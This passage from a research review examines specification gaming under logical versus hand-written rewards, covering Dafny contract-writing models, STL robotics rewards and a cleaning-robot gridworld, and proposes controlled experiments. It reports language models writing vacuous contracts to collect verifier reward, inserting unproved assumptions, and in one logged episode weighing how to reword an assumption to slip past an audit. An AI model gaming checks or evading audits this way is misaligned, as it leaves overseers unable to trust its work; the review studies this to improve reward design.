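Weak contracts become a bigger problem when the model writes them itself. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and asked for the missing contracts and proof hints. The verifier accepts a contract if the program meets it, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a contract that requires very little. One program searched a square grid for a princess. The model rewarded by the verifier wrote a contract requiring each coordinate of the result to lie between −1 and the last row or column. A program that always returned the top-left corner would satisfy it.

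Yan and colleagues then added a reward for strength. A new contract earned it if Dafny could prove that the contract allowed every input a reference contract allowed and guaranteed at least as much about the output. They scored both versions on 512 held-out programs.

| Model size (parameters) | Reward | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Verifier only | 92.8% | 20.7% |
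| 0.5 billion | With strength check | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | Verifier only | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | With strength check | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | Verifier only | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | With strength check | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verifier-only reward, at least 72% of the smallest model's answers passed the verifier without matching the reference. This roughly measures how often the model used the exploit, but it also includes some contracts that are merely different from the reference and some that Dafny failed to compare. The strength measure is independent for the verifier-only models but not for the others, because they were trained on it.

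The reference contract can also be weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The program's reference contract says only that if the program answers yes, a matching item exists, so a program that always answers no would satisfy it. A model trained to match the reference added a condition that covered only the first item in the list, which was enough for full reward.

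### Rewarding contracts for what they rule out

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested contracts against false outputs instead of the reference. A language model proposed inputs for each program, the researchers ran the program to get the true outputs, and a language model then proposed plausible false ones, which a good contract should reject. The reward adds the scores from four stages, each of which counts only if the earlier ones succeed: 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for passing the verifier, and 0.50 times the share of false outputs that the contract rejects.

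Their running example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, where the true output is 5, the false outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the false output is 99. The stage weights give these rewards:

| Contract | Accepted by the verifier? | False outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50, cut to 0 by a safeguard |
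| Result is at least −1 | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| For non-empty lists, result is at least every element | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| Result is at least every element and, for non-empty lists, is one of them | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| Complete contract | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Complete contract with a missing proof hint | No | Not tested | 0.20 |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues give zero to vacuous annotations such as "ensures true" or "requires false", because otherwise a contract that promises nothing would earn more than a complete one whose proof is unfinished. They also give zero to answers that change the program or contain "assume" statements. The rule against vacuous annotations is narrow. "Result is at least −1" rules out −5, so it is not vacuous and should still earn 0.50.

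An ablation experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model removed parts of the reward in turn to see what each contributed. The model was tested on 232 longer programs that it had not trained on. The scores are averages for a single answer.

| Reward | Accepted by the verifier | False outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the false-output stage | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
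| Without the verifier stage | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |

Without the verifier stage, the model rejected the most false outputs and wrote the fewest provable contracts. This fits the incentive, because without that stage a contract that rejects every output, including the correct one, earns the maximum reward. The last column must therefore count contracts that failed verification, so a high number there is not evidence of good contracts.

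The comparison with reference contracts is a better test because the SpecRL models did not train on it. The 7-billion-parameter SpecRL model, given eight answers per program, matched or beat the reference at least once on 21 of the 232 programs. A model trained on the reference comparison did so on 18, and the model without reinforcement learning did so on 15. The differences are small, and each reward had only one training run.

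Tan did not train the same model on ordinary program tests or another hand-written score, and neither did Huang, Zhang and colleagues. Their experiments therefore show which exploits survive a logical reward, but not whether there are fewer of them than under a hand-written one. There could be more or fewer, because each kind of reward accepts some programs that the other would reject. The cowbell program would fail its first test, and a program that memorised the tests would fail an exact contract.

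### Penalising tampering

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate safeguards. Its models have up to 20 turns with a live verifier to write code and proofs for fixed contracts. The reward gives partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds, and an audit can overrule the verifier.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
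| Partial proof, contract unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Changed contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues also measured how often submissions failed the audit. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, between 10% and 45% failed at the start of training, depending on the size of the model. The rate fell during training for every model, reaching near zero for the largest, which has 35 billion parameters. Some early failures may have been copying mistakes rather than tampering, since the models had not yet trained on the reward. Ma and colleagues did not train a model without the audit, so their results don't establish how much tampering a reward from the verifier alone would have caused.

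One logged episode shows tampering. The model recognised that the contract was impossible to satisfy, then added an unproved assumption, and the verifier accepted the result. The audit penalised this. On the next turn, the model wrote about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. The check looks for a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss any that aren't on the list.

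Holding the contract constant also preserves its flaws. The program that returns 0 for every set of cowbells leaves its contract unchanged and makes no assumptions, so it would earn the top score of 3.

Even a good contract may describe something other than the code that matters. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model to repair real software projects, rewarding it for both a patch and a small verified program that captured the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the small program, not the patch. At its best, the model produced a fully verified program for 88.1% of the held-out issues, but its patches passed the projects' own hidden tests for only 72.5%.

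## Why controlled evidence is scarce and what a decisive experiment needs

Nobody seems to have trained agents on a logical reward and a hand-written reward that carry the same information and then counted the exploits. This is due more to how researchers in this field work than to technical obstacles, as four recent papers on learning from formal specifications illustrate.

### What four recent papers compared

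*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits an STL formula into subgoals with deadlines and rewards the agent for reaching each one. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) shows that formulas can contain conditions such as distances directly, so designers don't have to program a labelling function. The method in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) rewards each completed stage of a formula and adjusts those rewards during training. AutoSpec, from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026), tightens a formula when agents fail to learn from it.

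| Paper | Agents compared | Measure of success | Runs per method | Hand-written reward trained? | Unwanted behaviour counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | The new method and five others, all on the same formulas | Share of test starts from which the agent satisfies the formula | 7 | No | No |
| Olivieri and colleagues | Four versions of one algorithm, all on the same logical reward | Success rate, cumulative reward | 20 | No | No |
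| Kwon and colleagues | The new rewards, three reward machine methods and a simpler progress reward | Task completion, normalised return | 10 | No | No |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | Two algorithms, each with and without AutoSpec | Estimated probability of satisfying the formula | 5 | No | Only as failure to learn |

All four papers propose a way to learn from formulas, so the researchers compare its success rate and learning speed with those of other methods that learn from the same formula. Comparing it with an agent trained on a hand-written reward would not test what they claim. Instead, they cite earlier work for the advantage over hand-written rewards. Ambadkar and colleagues write that specification-guided algorithms outperform those that need manual reward engineering, citing two earlier papers instead of running their own experiment.

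Returns under different rewards have no common unit, so researchers comparing them need a shared measure of success. In the robot arm experiments, Li and colleagues judged every agent by the logical formula. An agent that satisfies the formula in an unintended way then counts as a success. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe a similar habit beyond logical rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where they point out that reinforcement learning researchers often use the reward function both to train agents and to measure their success.

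A success rate can also hide behaviour that breaks the formula. Kwon and colleagues give an example in which a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. They compute two rewards from the formula. One pays for each stage completed, and the other also charges for every step without progress. With a discount factor of 0.9, three possible routes earn these returns:

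| Route | Reward for progress | Progress reward with a charge for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag at step 10, never reaches orange | **0.39** | −1.15 |
| Orange flag at step 16, blue flag at step 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Straight into the yellow flag at step 5 | 0 | **−0.69** |

Only the middle route completes the task, and neither reward ranks it first. With the penalty for delay, touching the forbidden flag scores highest, because it ends the episode and stops the penalties. Kwon and colleagues fix this by raising the reward for any stage that agents keep failing to reach. In the example, the reward for the final flag rises from 1 to 101, and the complete route then earns 13.85, far more than the other two. These figures are calculated for chosen routes, not measured from trained robots. For trained agents, they report completion rates and returns, which do not distinguish an agent that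 broke a rule from one that ran out of time.

AutoSpec's experiments contain a similar case. In a grid of nine rooms, the target area for one stage included part of a blocked room, and agents that entered it could not get out. Agents satisfied the specification 15% of the time before AutoSpec cut the blocked part out of the target, and 85% afterwards. Ambadkar and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn from a coarse specification, but it looks more like specification gaming caused by the labelling function. AutoSpec trains a separate policy for each stage, so if a later stage follows, a policy that walks into the blocked room has reached its own target and made the next stage impossible.

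A fair comparison also needs two clearly different rewards, but in practice logical and hand-written rewards overlap. Meng and colleagues' reward adds up a distance to the current subgoal, a bonus for each subgoal, a bonus for finishing and a penalty for breaking a rule, with hand-set weights of 0.5, 20, 20 and about −3. Agents trained on robustness alone succeeded 11.73% of the time in the simplest environment, against 88.99% for the full method. Most of the gain came from the distance term, a standard ingredient of hand-written rewards.

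Research on specification gaming has mostly studied rewards other than logical ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments with programs that detect six categories of hacking. The frequency of hacking varied with how often the reward arrived and how closely it matched the true objective. Logical rewards can differ from hand-written ones in both respects, so an experiment that ignores these differences could attribute to logic an effect caused by the timing of the reward.

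### A cleaning robot with a separate true score

Osei's cleaning robot, from October 2026, involves no logic, but the study measures gaming better than most of those that do. Besides the sensor reading, Osei keeps a separate true reward, which gives 1 point for each piece of dirt that reaches the bin, and no agent trains on it. In every attempt of 40 steps,

gain in sensor reading = pieces delivered + pieces under rugs + pieces picked up but never delivered.

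The equation holds because every piece that leaves the sensor's view ends up in exactly one of these three places. The gap between the training reward and the true reward therefore equals the number of hidden or undelivered pieces. This gap is harder to calculate in most environments.

| | Sensor reward only | Sensor reward with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor reading (20 at the start) | 23 | 23 |
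| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces under rugs | 2 | 0 |
| Picked up, never delivered | 1 | 1 |

The sensor reading is the same for both agents, so only the separate score distinguishes them. The last row follows from the equation and corrects two errors in the paper. Osei lists a gain of 2 for the agent without penalties, but a rise from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3. Osei also writes that the other agent abandoned no dirt, but the reported penalty count of 1, with no rugs, implies one undelivered piece.

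The study is a weak comparison of the two rewards. Osei reports one trained agent of each kind, and the agent with penalties trained for longer, with demonstrations making up half of each batch of its training data. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the agent without penalties, so the penalties alone apparently did not keep it delivering.

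Osei's hand-coded honest policy suggests a way to solve the problem of scale, which is to express each agent's training reward as a share of what the honest policy would earn from the same reward. The honest policy gained 3.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 pieces on average, so by the equation it left 0.3 pieces undelivered. Osei's penalty was 2 per hidden or undelivered piece, so the honest policy would earn 3.9 − 0.6 = 3.3 under the penalised reward. The trained agent earned 3 − 2 = 1.

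| | Training reward, as a share of the honest policy's | Deliveries, as a share of the honest policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 77% | 0% |
| Sensor reward with penalties | 30% | 56% |

These shares are rough because they leave out the small shaping rewards and the honest policy's averages come from 20 other maps, but the difference between the two agents is clear. The agent without penalties gamed its reward, collecting most of what was available while doing none of the job. The agent with penalties did about half the job and collected a third of the reward, which looks like unfinished learning.

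### The missing experiment

The same gridworld could host a direct test with four groups of agents.

| | Sensor readings only | Sensor readings plus rug, pick-up and bin events |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written reward** | 1 point for each cell that reads as clean | Points for deliveries, penalties for rugs |
| **Logical reward** | "Eventually no cell reads as dirty" | "Eventually all dirt is in the bin, and never use a rug" |

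Comparing the rows within a column isolates the effect of the reward's form, and comparing the columns within a row isolates the effect of the information. If the results resemble those of the boat race, both rewards in the left column will lead to the rug exploit and both in the right column mostly will not, but nobody has tested this.

To match the information behind the logical and hand-written rewards, the researchers would list in advance every event and measurement that either reward's author may use. The agents should match too. A reward machine gives its agent a memory of past stages, so an agent with a hand-written reward should observe the same record.

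Each reward should then get the same amount of tuning, which is practical. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains agents on it and revises the code, and it gives each system a matched training budget. A similar budget, perhaps 40 trial runs per reward, would also work when people write the rewards. The final runs should use fresh seeds and more than one learning algorithm, because tuning can fit a reward to the algorithm used. When Booth and colleagues ranked candidate rewards for a small gridworld by the true performance of the resulting agents, the rankings were largely uncorrelated between algorithms and settings.

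Different groups should write the logical and the hand-written rewards, and neither group should know which exploits the researchers expect. In the cart-pole comparison, the researchers who named the drift exploit also wrote the formula against it. Each group should have several people, each writing their own reward, because 60 training runs on one formula and 60 on one weighted sum can show only which of those two rewards is better.

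The researchers would judge every agent by a hidden independent measure. A simulator's own reward is unsafe for this purpose because agents can score well on it while behaving badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the simulator's reward for humanoid tasks, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. In another simulator, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Counting specific events, such as pieces of dirt in the bin or contacts above a force limit, is safer.

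People will still need to check for some exploits. The two raters in that study agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether its behaviour looked natural (0.54). Raters should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the robot covered any dirt, and they should not know which reward the agent trained on.

Researchers need to list the exploits before training starts, or they may look harder for exploits of the reward they trust less. The list should separate exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a simulator bug, although Dharna and colleagues note that the boundary is fuzzy. A third category can hold exploits nobody predicted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, asks reports of reward hacking to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging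 exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Checking for persistence means retraining the agent with the loophole closed. If a cleaning agent still leaves the floor dirty after that, it probably never learned to clean.

Finally, the researchers should publish the training reward and the true result of every run, not only averages. Readers could then compare each run with the honest policy and classify it as success, gaming or learning failure. An average hides these differences, because five successes and five exploits can give the same mean score as ten half-trained agents.

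### How many training runs

Suppose 30% of runs exploit the hand-written reward and 10% exploit the logical one. The usual approximation for the number of runs each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two exploit rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 59, or about 60 runs per group. An exact test is stricter and needs about 70.

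| Exploit rate, hand-written | Exploit rate, logical | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | about 17 |
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |

Researchers in this area typically use 4 to 10 seeds. With ten runs per group, even a result of four exploits against none would not be statistically significant in an exact test, because chance alone produces a split that uneven about 9% of the time. Such an experiment would detect a fall in the exploit rate from 30% to 10% in only about 6% of attempts. Finding no exploits in ten runs is weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

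Errors in detecting exploits further increase the number of runs needed. Shihab's programs caught 81.7% of hacking. If a detector caught that share and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs (an assumed figure), true hacking rates of 30% and 10% would be measured as 28% and 13%, and each group would need about 104 runs instead of 60.

The experiment would need a moderate amount of computing time. A training run in the experiments of Meng and colleagues took between 5 and 90 minutes on one rented cloud machine, so two groups of 60 runs would take between 10 hours and about a week. All four groups would take twice as long. Adalat and Belardinelli repeated their gridworld training 500 times. The larger risk is choosing a task on which no agent games the hand-written reward, because then there is no gaming to reduce. A pilot with 20 runs would catch most such cases.

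### The objection that matching removes the advantage

A defender of logical rewards could reject a design that gives both authors the same list of events. On this view, writing a formula helps because it makes the designer state more. The operators "always" and "eventually" lead the designer to ask what must never happen and what must happen in the end, questions that someone adjusting a weighted sum may not ask. In the toaster experiment, the formula included the table and the hand-written reward did not. Giving both authors the same list removes this advantage, so the experiment could find no difference even if logic helps designers in practice.

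The objection is a good one. If it is right, the benefit comes from the designer's thinking, and a plain-English checklist might provide it just as well. The claim would then be about people, and testing it would require evidence from people.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether STL specifications would always lead a team to win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worst on specifications that allowed a losing plan, misjudging them more than half the time, and this is the mistake that leaves a loophole in a formula. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly.

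These participants read other people's formulas, whereas designers write their own, which may be harder. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which students and researchers often made mistakes when translating English into temporal logic but did well translating temporal logic into English. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

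People are also bad at writing rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward for a gridworld agent that should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward was not the best policy for the task. Many experts had rated how good each situation was on its own, but the algorithm adds the ratings up over time.

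This finding is probably the best argument for logical rewards. When a formula is judged over a whole attempt, the designer is not prompted to rate individual moments. But the benefit can disappear when software turns the formula into a reward for every step. Under the Island Navigation formulas, an agent could earn more by staying on dry land than by reaching its goal.

### Testing designers instead of rewards

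A second experiment would use the designer, rather than the training run, as the unit of analysis. Researchers would give every participant the same task description in English, the same simulator and the same amount of time, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would write a hand-written reward, and the second would write a formula or reward machine. The third would answer a short checklist in plain English (what must always hold, what must eventually happen, what must never happen) and then write a hand-written reward. If the checklist group did as well as the logic group, any benefit over the first group would come from the questions rather than the logic.

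*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) is a precedent for the scoring. It had 14 robotics experts write rewards for simulated driving and judged the results by seven types of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The experts could not use these checks as features in their rewards.

In a small gridworld, researchers can also compute the best policy for each reward exactly, as Booth and colleagues did. If that policy is unintended, the cause is the reward, not a failure to learn. Training would still be needed to test whether agents find the exploit in practice.

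The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. If 53% of hand-written rewards fail to encode the task, detecting a drop to 27% takes roughly 52 designers per group, or 156 across three groups. Booth and colleagues had 30. Fewer would be enough if each person worked under all three conditions, since differences in skill would then cancel out. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used that approach, with participants choosing rewards under three kinds of assistance. In this comparison, though, someone who has just written "never cover the dirt" in a formula will probably remember it when writing a weighted sum, so each condition would need a different task.

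Language models could stand in for some of the designers. The benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* already has models write rewards from a task description without seeing the simulator's own reward, and researchers could ask the same models for logical formulas instead. This would produce hundreds of specifications at little expense, but specifications from one model are not as independent as those from different designers. A model whose training data describes the rug trick may also avoid it whatever notation it uses.

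The two experiments can also use the same formulas. After the designers finish, another person could translate each formula into a weighted sum with the same conditions. If agents game the translations as rarely as the originals, the benefit came from the designers stating more conditions. If they game the translations more often, the form of the reward also matters.
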